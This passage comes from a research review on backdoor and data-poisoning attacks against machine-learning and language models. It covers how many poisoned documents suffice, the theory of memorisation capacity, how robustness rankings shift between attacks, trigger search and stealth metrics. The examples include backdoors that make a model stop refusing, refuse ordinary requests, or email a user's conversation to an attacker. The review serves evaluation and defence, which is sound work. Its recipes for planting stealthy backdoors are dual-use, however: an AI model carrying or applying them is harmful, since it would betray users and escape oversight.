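| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 50,000 | 0.006% → 0.032% | 3 → 16 | 2.8 points |
| RTE (pairs of short texts) | 2,490 | 0.402% → 1.566% | 10 → 39 | 1.3 points |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 60,000 | 0.035% → 0.120% | 21 → 72 | 2.2 points |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 162,770 | 0.031% → 0.121% | 50 → 197 | 1.4 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 1,281,167 | 0.004% → 0.010% | 51 → 128 | 3.3 points |

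Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report raising the resistance point three to five times, which is accurate for four rows of their results, but on ImageNet the gain was 2.5 times. Larger gains reduced accuracy much more. On CIFAR-10, raising the resistance point about ninefold lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, and raising it 104-fold lowered accuracy by 42.4 points. The resistant settings can also reduce accuracy on rare classes. They did so for cats after the researchers removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, probably because a model that doesn't learn from small groups of unusual examples also fails to learn from some genuine ones.

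In a small trial on FashionMNIST, the search could also change parts of the architecture. The resistance point rose from 0.028% to 0.192%, with a loss of 0.9 points. So the method can compare architectures if the evaluator can train each one many times.

### How well does the lower bound hold up?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the bound on CIFAR-10 with four more realistic backdoors, which they had strengthened to need less poison. All four still needed more than the 3 images that the sub-task needed. A clean-label attack needed 9, a backdoor with two target labels about 27, a single-pixel trigger 97, and a moving, resizing pattern 128. The resistant settings raised these numbers by factors of 2.7 to 3.7, compared with 5.3 for the sub-task, so they protect less against these attacks than the sub-task result suggests.

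Four attacks on one dataset only modestly support a claim about every realistic backdoor. Comparing percentages can also exaggerate the gap between an attack and the sub-task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe a "few-shot" attack by other researchers as an order of magnitude weaker than the sub-task because it needs 0.08% of a training set rather than 0.006%. But the few-shot attack's training set contained only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or 10,000 images, so 0.08% was just 8 images.

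A bound of 3 images also leaves little room for error, since one image more or less changes it by a third. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to backdoor linear models and networks built from ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron, even if the attacker doesn't know all the training data. The sub-task therefore can't be treated as a mathematical minimum, though the proofs don't show that one image would backdoor the CIFAR-10 classifier. The next section discusses whether a model that resists the sub-task better also resists other attacks better.

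Even a perfect lower bound would cover only attackers who poison data. The resistance point does not apply to the handcrafted and architectural backdoors described earlier, which need no poisoned examples.

The resistance point also describes a training pipeline, not a finished model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that a backdoor already in the data doesn't disturb the measurement as long as its trigger differs from the noise pattern. This is convenient for engineers who don't trust the source of their data, but it means that a pipeline with an excellent resistance point could still produce a backdoored model every time.

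Someone who has only downloaded a model cannot compute the number, because every point on the curve requires a new training run. The full procedure takes around 500 runs. For CIFAR-10, at 8 to 10 minutes per run, that is roughly three days on one graphics processor. For ImageNet, at nearly three hours per run, it would be about two months, although the researchers saved time by stopping unpromising runs early. Pretraining a large language model 500 times to audit it would be impractical.

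### A number of documents or a share of the data?

A more basic difficulty is that the ranking in the table above depends on the unit. Measured as a share of the data, ImageNet is the easiest of the five to poison and RTE is the hardest, requiring a share 100 times as large. Measured in number of examples, CIFAR-10 is the easiest, RTE is the second easiest, and ImageNet is the hardest. The models and tasks also differ, so the table can't show which unit is the right one.

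Souly and colleagues addressed this question in October 2025 with the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining up to that time. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models were trained on much more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random starting points for each number, for a total of 72 models.

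Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. For a text of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

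where $P$ is the probability given to each token after the ones before it. Gibberish scores high because each token is a surprise. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every size, far above the threshold of 50 for a successful attack, whereas 100 documents never worked.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion, so the poisoning rates were

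$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \times 10^9} = 0.0035\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \times 10^9} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The two models are equally easy to poison by number of documents, but the larger one looks far less secure by share of the data because it needs a share about 22 times smaller. An attacker who could poison only 0.00016% of the smaller model's text could insert about 12 documents, and even 100 were too few to plant a backdoor.

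Whether to measure poison as a number of documents or as a fraction of the dataset depends on what limits the attacker. Someone who writes web pages and hopes a crawler collects them is limited by how many pages they can write, so for them the models are equally hard to attack. Someone who controls a fixed fraction of a data source, such as one contractor among many, can place more poison as the dataset grows. A developer who plans to dilute possible poison with trusted text should use the number of documents, because Souly and colleagues found that dilution gave little protection.

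Before this result, researchers had usually assumed that attackers needed to poison a certain percentage of the data. That percentage does predict general damage to a model well. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poisoning rate $\epsilon$ rose, and found that this roughly followed a power law, $C\epsilon^a$. The paper didn't test backdoors. A backdoor can survive the addition of clean data because clean data almost never contradict it.

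The "near-constant" result is only approximate, because the researchers tried just three numbers of documents. Each model's true threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250, so thresholds could differ by a factor of up to 2.5 without this showing in the results. That is small compared with a 22-fold difference in clean data. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may have offset some of the dilution in the main comparison.

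Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they could vary the data more cheaply. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. Their best-fitting formula, for $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, was

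$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Under this formula, reaching an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas fit similarly well, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo with a backdoor that made it switch to German. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Changing the learning rate had a larger effect than changing the dataset size. In a dataset of 1,000, the number needed to pass 80% rose from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest, a 16-fold range of rates. Mithridates also found that changing the training settings alone moved the resistance point severalfold. If two models are trained with different settings, a difference in their poison counts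 may therefore come from the settings.

An attack's success also depends on how the poisoned examples are arranged in the training data. When Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-weight model, packing more poisoned examples into each batch made the attack less efficient. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. In the Llama experiments, placing all the poisoned examples at the start and following them with 100,000 clean examples reduced the ASR to nearly zero.

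### Where the constant number breaks down

Gibberish is an easy target behaviour, and Souly and colleagues left open whether harder ones would need more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* indicates that they can need vastly more. As mentioned earlier, 250 documents had no effect on whether its finished agents ran the attacker's command. With 50,000 documents and the rare-character trigger, the results were erratic:

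| Agent size (weights) | Share of pretraining text poisoned | Pass@32 after all training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Every row has the same number of documents, and the highest poisoning rate produced the lowest success, so neither the document count nor the poisoning rate predicts the outcome. But each row is a single training run, and such runs vary a lot, so chance may account for much of the pattern. The 4-billion-weight agent reached 20.0% in a run with ten times as many documents.

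Other comparisons in the same work are more reliable because they average three runs and keep both the number and the share of poisoned documents fixed. With the folder-path trigger and 0.1% of the text poisoned, larger models were easier to backdoor. Pass@32 was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest.

The wording of the poison had an even larger effect. Those results came from documents that stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. When the documents imitated conversations in which an assistant ran the command, the largest agent's Pass@32 was only 3.2%. An evaluator who tested only the imitation conversations would have judged that agent far more resistant than it was.

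A backdoor has to survive the later stages of training, which explains part of the gap between gibberish and malicious commands. When Souly and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo a German backdoor and then trained it on about 100 extra examples of answering German questions in English, the attack success rate fell below 30%. Planting a backdoor can therefore take far fewer documents than planting one that lasts until the model is released.

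Fine-tuning studies from 2026 disagree about whether to measure poison by the number of examples or by their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors that make an agent issue hidden tool calls, supports using the number. Its 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B varied the poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the clean ones from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, and success became common from about 1,000. Grouping the runs by share of poison showed no steady trend. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, though, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold range for Llama. The clean examples also helped the attacker, because a model trained on more poison than clean data began to misbehave without the trigger.

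*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports the opposite, concluding that the percentage of poisoned data matters. It fine-tuned Gemma-3 on data poisoned to influence how the model talks about a chosen subject, such as Catholicism. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, both 40% poisoned. That comparison alone is ambiguous, because if 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough for the full effect, doubling them would have changed nothing even if the number mattered rather than the percentage.

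*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share of the dataset is enough to predict whether a backdoor will work. The backdoor was meant to make a model answer anyone called Michael in German. Adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones could strengthen the effect at first and weaken it later. A Gemma-3 model trained on 15,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones never showed the behaviour. In contrast, 500 poisoned examples became less effective once the average batch contained fewer than one of them, which happens with batches of 128 when the whole dataset exceeds 64,000 examples.

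A third possible unit is the average number of poisoned examples per batch, which is the poisoning rate multiplied by the batch size. It can't be a general rule, however, because the largest model in the gibberish experiment was trained on data with one poisoned document per billion tokens. Nearly all of its batches must have contained no poisoned documents, and the model still learned the backdoor.

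More complicated triggers also require more poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) varied a measure of trigger complexity, $k$, and trained on up to 10,000 poisoned examples. The number needed grew with $k$. At $k=9$ some attempts failed even with all 10,000, and at $k=10$ most did. A figure such as 250 documents therefore applies only to the trigger and target behaviour it was measured for, and using it for others could give an estimate that is wrong by orders of magnitude in either direction.

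### Memorisation capacity

The idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data has a theoretical counterpart from several years earlier. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) argue that a learning problem is vulnerable to backdoors when there is spare capacity, meaning room to learn extra rules about unusual inputs without changing any answer on ordinary ones.

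A small example shows how this works. Suppose every input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In ordinary data, $x_1$ lies between −1 and 1, $x_2$ is always 0, and the correct label is the sign of $x_1$. The learner can choose any classifier of the form

$$h(x) = \text{sign}(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$$

Ordinary data require $w_1$ to be positive but place no limit on $w_2$, because they always multiply it by zero. An attacker can use $x_2 = 1$ as the trigger. With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$, every triggered input gives $x_1 + 2$, which is positive, and the answers on ordinary inputs stay the same. The bright pixels in the corner of the handwritten digits worked in much the same way, since that corner was dark in all the ordinary images.

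Manoj and Blum generalise this. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that gives the true labels, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the family of classifiers that the learner can choose from. Take $k$ separate sets of inputs, $X_1,\dots,X_k$, and assign each set a label $b_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The learner can memorise these sets if, for every possible assignment, $\mathcal{H}$ contains a classifier $\hat h$ such that

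$$\hat h(x) = b_i \text{ for all } x \in X_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary data. The memorisation capacity is the largest $k$ for which such sets exist. In the example it is at least 1, because the attacker can force either label by making $w_2$ strongly positive or strongly negative. More generally, if the data occupy only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least $d-s$. If the data fill the whole space, the capacity of linear classifiers can be zero, because any change to the weights would alter some ordinary answers.

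Their main result is that an attack exists exactly when this capacity, counted over sets that the attacker's permitted triggers can produce, is at least 1. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}\left(\text{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is how often the trigger may fail, $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and $\text{VC}(\mathcal{H})$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that classifiers in the family can label in every possible way. The amount of clean data doesn't appear in the formula, so, as Manoj and Blum point out, the poisoned share can shrink toward zero as clean data is added and the attack can still work. The same thing happened in the later pretraining experiments with backdoors that make a model output gibberish.

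Memorisation capacity is less helpful for comparing real networks. It is a property of a family of classifiers and a data distribution, not of one trained network, and nobody knows how to compute it for a large network. A capacity of $k$ lets an attacker plant $k$ backdoors at once, but a higher capacity doesn't mean that each backdoor needs less poison. The formula is also very loose for deep networks, whose VC dimension is usually at least about as large as their number of weights. The CIFAR-10 classifier had 11 million weights, so a bound of this kind would require millions of poisoned images, although 3 were enough.

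The result also assumes a learner that fits every training example perfectly, including the poisoned ones. Mithridates gains its extra resistance partly from settings that prevent such a perfect fit, so the theory cannot describe that gain. (Guarantees that a training method will withstand a stated amount of poison are a different tool, covered in the section on proofs.)

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) relates the trigger strength needed, $\alpha$, to the poisoned share of the data, $\pi$, for a network with a single neuron. As $\pi$ shrinks, $\alpha$ grows in proportion to $\pi^{-1/2}$ if the neuron cannot learn new features from the data. If it can, $\alpha$ grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, because the poison turns part of the neuron into a trigger detector. Suppose the clean data grow 22-fold, as they did between the smallest and largest language models, and the number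 of poisoned examples stays the same. The trigger must become about 4.7 times stronger without feature learning, but only about 2.2 times stronger with it.

The study proposes this as a mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned examples. It can explain only part of that result, because Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every size without needing to strengthen it.

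## Does a ranking of models hold from one attack to another?

Attack success rates and poison counts both depend on which attack the evaluator chooses. In most experiments, the ranking of models also changes from one attack to the next, so an evaluator can't reliably compare two models using a single attack.

The clearest exception is Mithridates, whose resistant training settings helped against all four realistic attacks as well as the primitive sub-task. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared two ways of training the same network, and every attack made it output a chosen label. Comparisons between different models and different target behaviours have been much less consistent.

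### Six models and four goals

For ToxScreen, released in July 2026, Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned six language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The backdoors had the four goals listed in the table below. The researchers used the triggers described earlier and the phrase "the year is 2027", with "the year is 2026" in the clean examples. They placed triggers at the start, the end or random positions in the prompt. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, most often 10%. The rest were the same instructions without the trigger, paired with normal answers, and ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

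The table shows the ASR, in percent, of the strongest backdoor for each model and goal. The figures in brackets show how often the same model misbehaved without the trigger.

| Model | Stop refusing | Label harmful prompts safe | Hostile tone | Disparage one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38 (11) | 100 (13) | 83 (2) | 95 (0) |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 (13) | 100 (1) | 85 (1) | 63 (0) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 64 (1) | 100 (14) | 5 (2) | 92 (3) |
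| Llama-3.1-8B | 82 (23) | 15 (1) | 71 (1) | 97 (0) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79 (45) | 70 (0) | 75 (3) | 55 (0) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40 (0) | 96 (8) | 8 (1) | 100 (0) |

Llama-3.1-8B has the highest ASR for refusals and the lowest for mislabelling, at only 2% to 15%. Backdoors for a hostile tone worked in the models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion weights but hardly at all in those with 7 and 70 billion. No model in the table has a lower ASR than another on all four goals. If the models were ranked at random on each goal, about two of the 15 pairs would, on average, have one model lower on all four.

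A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. After subtracting the figures in brackets, the correlation between refusals and mislabelling is −0.6, and the average over all six pairs of goals is about −0.2. With only six models, a correlation at least as strong as 0.6, positive or negative, arises by chance about a quarter of the time. The table therefore gives no support to a common order, but it also doesn't show that resistance to one goal makes a model weaker against another.

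### Searching for the trigger

Hughes and colleagues also tested whether a defender with the access described earlier could find a planted trigger. They mixed the true trigger with about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by ASR. The true trigger came first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

This was a generous test, because the true trigger was on the list and the researchers knew where in the prompt to put it. A defender could cover every one-token trigger by trying the model's whole vocabulary, but could not cover longer phrases this way. Three methods that searched without such a list never found the planted trigger, though they produced other strings that made the model misbehave.

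The search also changes how to read the ASR table. In Qwen3-4B's mislabelling backdoor, 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label, so we can learn little about that particular trigger from its ASR of 100%. The usual control, which tests prompts with nothing added, did not reveal this because the model made the error on only 1% of them. In the same model's refusal backdoor, 344 random tokens ranked above the true trigger.

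To separate planted triggers from such tokens, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to an input alter the way the behaviour depends on the weights. They call this quantity $\sigma_1$ and compare its value with and without a candidate $c$:

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

Planted triggers tended to lower the ratio. Keeping only candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the description of the method sets the ratio cutoff at 0.70, so the looser cutoff of 0.80 needs testing on new models.

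The four goals also responded differently to pruning. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate words in a text to each other, cut the average ASR of the refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%. Structured pruning at the same level cut the ASR of the hostile-tone backdoors from 46% to about 26%. At 90% pruning, the hostile-tone ASR rose to between 61% and 81%, although the models scored no better than chance on general knowledge.

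### Changing one name or one phrase

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 language models, which allows a better estimate of how closely two rankings agree. Both of its attacks poisoned preference data, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. One attack made a model mention a chosen name or topic, and the other made its answers less helpful, truthful, honest or faithful to instructions. Both used the trigger "What do you think?", and each score is the poisoned model's result minus the result for a model trained on clean data.

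The models' average scores on the two attacks have a rank correlation of 0.58. In 163 of the 231 possible pairs of models, or 71%, the same model is more resistant to both attacks; chance would give 50%. So some models seem to be more resistant in general, but there are large exceptions. Yi-1.5-9b ranked 1st for resistance to the first attack and 14th for the second, while Llama-2-7b ranked 20th for the first and 7th for the second.

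Within the first attack, some rankings also reversed when the target changed, which the averages don't show. When the target was Tesla, the trigger raised mentions by 5.6 percentage points in Llama-3-8b and 58.9 in Qwen-1.5-4b. When the target was Trump, it raised them by 86.1 points in Llama-3-8b and 7.3 in Qwen-1.5-4b, so testing only one name would have given the wrong ranking for the other.

Changing the trigger also changed how the models compared. With "What do you think?", the Tesla attack scored 5.6 on Llama-3-8b and 64.8 on Qwen-1.5-14b, a gap of 59 points. With "SUDO", it scored 96.6 and 99.4, a gap of 3. With a row of dots, it scored higher on Llama, at 20.6 against 1.9 on Qwen. Qwen was more susceptible than Llama to six of the eight triggers tested, so testing several triggers would usually have identified the weaker model, but not the size of the difference.

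Model size didn't determine the ranking either. The average score for inserting names fell from 66.9 to 12.0 between the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2, but rose from 36.8 to 81.9 between the 4- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen-1.5.

### A more consistent difference between two families

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) found a more consistent difference between Qwen3-8B and Llama2-7B. They trained both models to follow instructions, with 20% of the data poisoned. The four triggers were the rare token "cf", a sentence about watching a film, a fixed sentence structure, and the style in which GPT-4o rewrites a prompt. They paired each trigger with two target behaviours, abusive answers and refusals of ordinary requests.

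Qwen3-8B had the lower ASR in seven of the eight combinations. With the trigger "cf" and abusive answers, for example, its ASR was 48.6%, against 83.5% for Llama2-7B. Kim and Lee suggest that the reason is pretraining: Qwen3-8B was trained on about 36 trillion tokens and Llama2-7B on about 2 trillion, so the same poison might shift Qwen less. The comparison can't test this because the models differ in many other ways. Also, the number of poisoned samples needed for a gibberish backdoor stays nearly constant as clean data grows, which suggests that extra clean data gives little protection.

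The eighth combination, the sentence-structure trigger with refusals, shows a substantial reversal once the refusals of clean models are subtracted. The ASR was similar for the two models, at 88.5% for Qwen and 87.2% for Llama, but a clean Llama model already refused 33.0% of these oddly worded prompts, compared with 8.7% for a clean Qwen model. The backdoor therefore raised the refusal rate by about 80 points for Qwen and 54 for Llama.

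### Resistance or inability?

A model can have a low attack success rate because it resists the backdoor, or because it cannot detect the trigger or produce the target behaviour. Such an inability gives little lasting protection, since further training might remove it and another trigger might be easier to detect.

Of the four models Kim and Lee tested, Qwen3-1.7B had the lowest ASR in six of eight combinations, including 7.3% and 7.8% with "cf". They attribute this to smaller models' limited ability to recognise triggers. Their own results make this doubtful as a general explanation. The still smaller Llama3.2-1B learned the "cf" backdoors with an ASR of 52% and 55%. Qwen3-1.7B also followed ordinary instructions better than the larger Llama2-7B when trained on clean data, responding correctly 80% of the time against 58%.

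On Qwen3-1.7B, the rewriting-style trigger produced abusive answers 94.0% of the time but refusals only 12.4% of the time. If the first figure is right, the model could detect the style, so the low refusal rate must have another cause. The 94.0% result needs to be replicated, though, because Kim and Lee describe this trigger in their discussion as one of the harder ones to detect.

An evaluator can use two extra training runs to check whether a backdoor failed because the model lacked the ability to learn it. One teaches the target behaviour without a trigger, and the other pairs the trigger with an easy, harmless output. If both succeed, lack of ability probably isn't the reason the backdoor failed. The ToxScreen table contains a rough version of the first test. OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.3-70B barely learned the hostile tone, but they learned to disparage the businessman at rates of 92% and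 100%, so they could produce negative text. Llama-3.1-8B could write the word "safe" and had learned one-token triggers for refusals, so inability is an unlikely explanation for its resistance to mislabelling.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that a German-language trigger gave uninterpretable results, probably because the model knew too little German. A test with that backdoor would measure the model's knowledge of German as well as its security.

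*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in one language works in others. Earlier work had reported success rates above 90% on BLOOM-7B and GPT-4o. Li and colleagues trained three models with 1 to 4 billion weights on English, Chinese and French examples, poisoning 200 of the 2,000 examples in either English or Chinese. The backdoor did not transfer in any of 24 tests. The researchers suggest that the models' multilingual abilities were too weak. But in Llama-3.2-3B, the English backdoor worked on at most 1% of English prompts, so there was almost nothing to transfer. The Chinese backdoors worked better in Chinese, so their failure to transfer is more informative.

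Li and colleagues also ran several other attacks on the same three models, and the order changed repeatedly. The ASRs are in percent, with the rate without a trigger in brackets where they measured it:

| Attack | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited weights, film reviews | 20.7 | 1.7 | 10.9 |
| Edited weights, news topics | 0 | 40.0 | 0 |
| Poisoned data, stop refusing | 84 (78) | 96 (10) | 64 (0) |
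| Poisoned data, malicious agent command | 90 (0) | 20 (15) | 0 (0) |
| Altered token embeddings | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Some of these figures are poor measures of security. Llama-3.2-3B classified only 49.9% of the film reviews correctly, which is no better than guessing between two labels. Llama-3.2-1B complied with 78% of harmful requests without any trigger, so its backdoor added only 6 percentage points. The agent attack allows a cleaner comparison between Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen, because neither misbehaved without the trigger. The last attack, which alters the numerical representations of words, worked every time on all three models, including Qwen, which looks secure against the agent attack.

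### Training recipe, judge or chance?

A low ASR may also mean that the evaluator used an ineffective method to plant the backdoor. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports ASRs on Gemma4-12B of 1.4% and 22.0% with two standard training recipes, but 95.7% with a third. On Qwen3.5-9B, all three exceeded 95%. Someone who tried only the first two recipes would have concluded that Gemma was far more secure than Qwen.

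Training and reporting choices in other studies could also affect how models rank. Li and colleagues could not plant the agent backdoor with LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights on equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, the backdoor worked every time. In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues used only LoRA for the 70-billion-weight model, trained different backdoors for one to six passes through the data, and reported the strongest result in each cell.

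Another recipe penalises changes in the model's behaviour on clean inputs. Under this recipe, Qwen3-4B had the highest refusal ASR of the four models tested, at 28%, although it has the lowest in the main table. Llama-3.1-8B's ASR fell to about 0–1%, but this isn't evidence of security, because the recipe also reduced the model's scores on two general tests to roughly chance level.

The judge can affect scores as much as the recipe does. In the main ToxScreen table, the refusal backdoors scored 82% on Llama-3.1-8B and 64% on OLMo-3-7B. In the trigger search, which used different prompts and may have used a different scoring rule, the scores were 97% and 87%. Each goal also has its own judge, but this matters less when ranking models within one goal, if the judge is equally reliable on every model's answers.

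The effect of chance is harder to assess because the ToxScreen table gives no spread across repeated training runs. Refusals were measured on 159 test prompts, so the standard error from the choice of prompts is at most about 4 points, and the difference between 82% and 79% could be due to chance. Variation between training runs may be much larger. Pass@32 had a standard deviation of about 30 points across the three runs of the 1.7-billion-weight agent described earlier.

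A standard formula gives the number of runs per model needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, when runs have standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If both $\sigma$ and $\Delta$ are 30 points, each model needs about 16 runs. For the 85-point gap between Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller models on mislabelling, the same calculation gives two, though an evaluator would want a few more to estimate the spread. Fewer runs would also do if fine-tuning results vary less than the pretraining results behind the 30-point $\sigma$, as they may. At 16 runs each, testing six models on four goals would take 384 runs with only one trigger and one recipe, which is less than half the number of models in ToxScreen.

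If resistance were a stable property of a model, a ranking from some attacks would predict the ranking on held-out attacks. The ranking would also hold when the evaluator tuned the attack equally hard for every model, and the gaps between models would exceed the variation between runs. None of these studies shows a ranking that meets all three conditions. The 71% agreement in PoisonBench is the best evidence of a general difference between models, but it covers only two attacks under one main training method. The primitive sub-task from Mithridates is a natural candidate for predicting resistance to other attacks, but nobody seems to have measured it on a range of architectures and checked whether the predictions hold.

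## Can a model be scored by how well its backdoor is hidden?

Attack success rates measure how well a backdoor works, and poison counts measure how much effort it takes to plant. An evaluator who knows the trigger can also measure how well the backdoor is hidden, by checking how much the trigger changes an input and what traces the backdoor leaves inside the network. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) calls these measurable differences footprints. Of two backdoored models, the one with the larger footprint might be safer, because its owner has a better chance of noticing the backdoor.

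### How large is a trigger?

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. If a trigger changes the $i$-th number by $\delta_i$, three standard distances measure the size of the whole change:

$$L_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i| \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad L_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

$L_1$ is the total change, $L_2$ gives extra weight to large changes, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number.

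A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, so a patch of three by three pixels covers 27 of them. If the patch changes each of the 27 by 0.5, it has an $L_1$ distance of 13.5, an $L_2$ distance of 2.6 and an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.5. A faint pattern that changes all 3,072 numbers by 0.03 has an $L_1$ distance of 92, an $L_2$ distance of 1.7 and an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.03. The patch is smaller than the pattern by the first distance and larger by the other two.

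The same thing happens with real triggers. These are average distances that Tajalli and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10:

| Attack and trigger | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a small patch | 13.2 | 2.84 | 0.811 |
| Grond, a faint computed pattern | 87.6 | 1.62 | 0.035 |
| Blend, a second picture mixed in faintly | 230 | 4.92 | 0.191 |

Each distance puts the three triggers in a different order. The patch has the smallest $L_1$ and the largest $L_\infty$.

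The numbers also depend on the size of the image and on whether the evaluator measures the trigger in training or in use. The DFBA attack uses a patch of fixed size, so its $L_1$ is 13.5 on both CIFAR-10 and a set of larger photographs, but its mean squared error, which averages over the whole image, is six times lower on the larger photographs. The Narcissus attack uses a fainter pattern in the poisoned training images than in the images that later trigger the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 its $L_\infty$ is 0.063 in training and 0.188 in use, so a person who inspects the training data sees a trigger a third as strong as the one used later.

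These distances don't measure what people notice, but researchers can test that directly. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a test in which 20 participants were told what triggers typically look like, then tried to pick the one poisoned image from each group of five. They were wrong nearly 80% of the time, about the same as if they had guessed. Such a test is more meaningful than a pixel distance, but whoever sets it up has to know which images carry the trigger.

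### Words, topics and prompt length

Pixel distances don't apply to other kinds of input. *CatBack* (2025), which presents an attack on models for tabular data, lists the usual substitutes. For text, researchers measure how much a trigger shifts the meaning or raises the perplexity. For speech, they compare the loudness of the trigger with that of the recording. Tables have no accepted measure, partly because a value can look normal on its own but odd beside the other values in its row, and it may take a specialist to notice.

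Nobody has a way to convert one of these units into another, and the word "pls" has no meaningful equivalent in pixels. Topic triggers are even harder to measure, because measuring a change requires a version of the input without the trigger. A question about the businessman's factories has no such version, because removing him makes it a different question.

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (May 2026) showed that the length of a prompt can also be a trigger. They poisoned the fine-tuning data of four language models with ordinary text of a chosen length, paired with the attacker's label. They tried three kinds of trigger: any length at or above a threshold, any length within a band, and one exact length. Success rates were above 96% for every model and kind of trigger, while a clean Gemma-3 model gave the attacker's label about 25% of the time. As few as 90 poisoned examples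 raised the average success rate to 91%.

Suppose a backdoor fires on any prompt of 90 tokens or more, and an evaluator defines the trigger's size as the number of tokens the attacker must add. The size is then 60 for a prompt of 30 tokens, one for a prompt of 89 and zero for a prompt of 100. Wen and colleagues trained a model to email the user's conversation to an attacker once the conversation grew long, so nobody had to add tokens on purpose. The model wrote the email command, with the right contents, in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and 75% of those of 700 or more.

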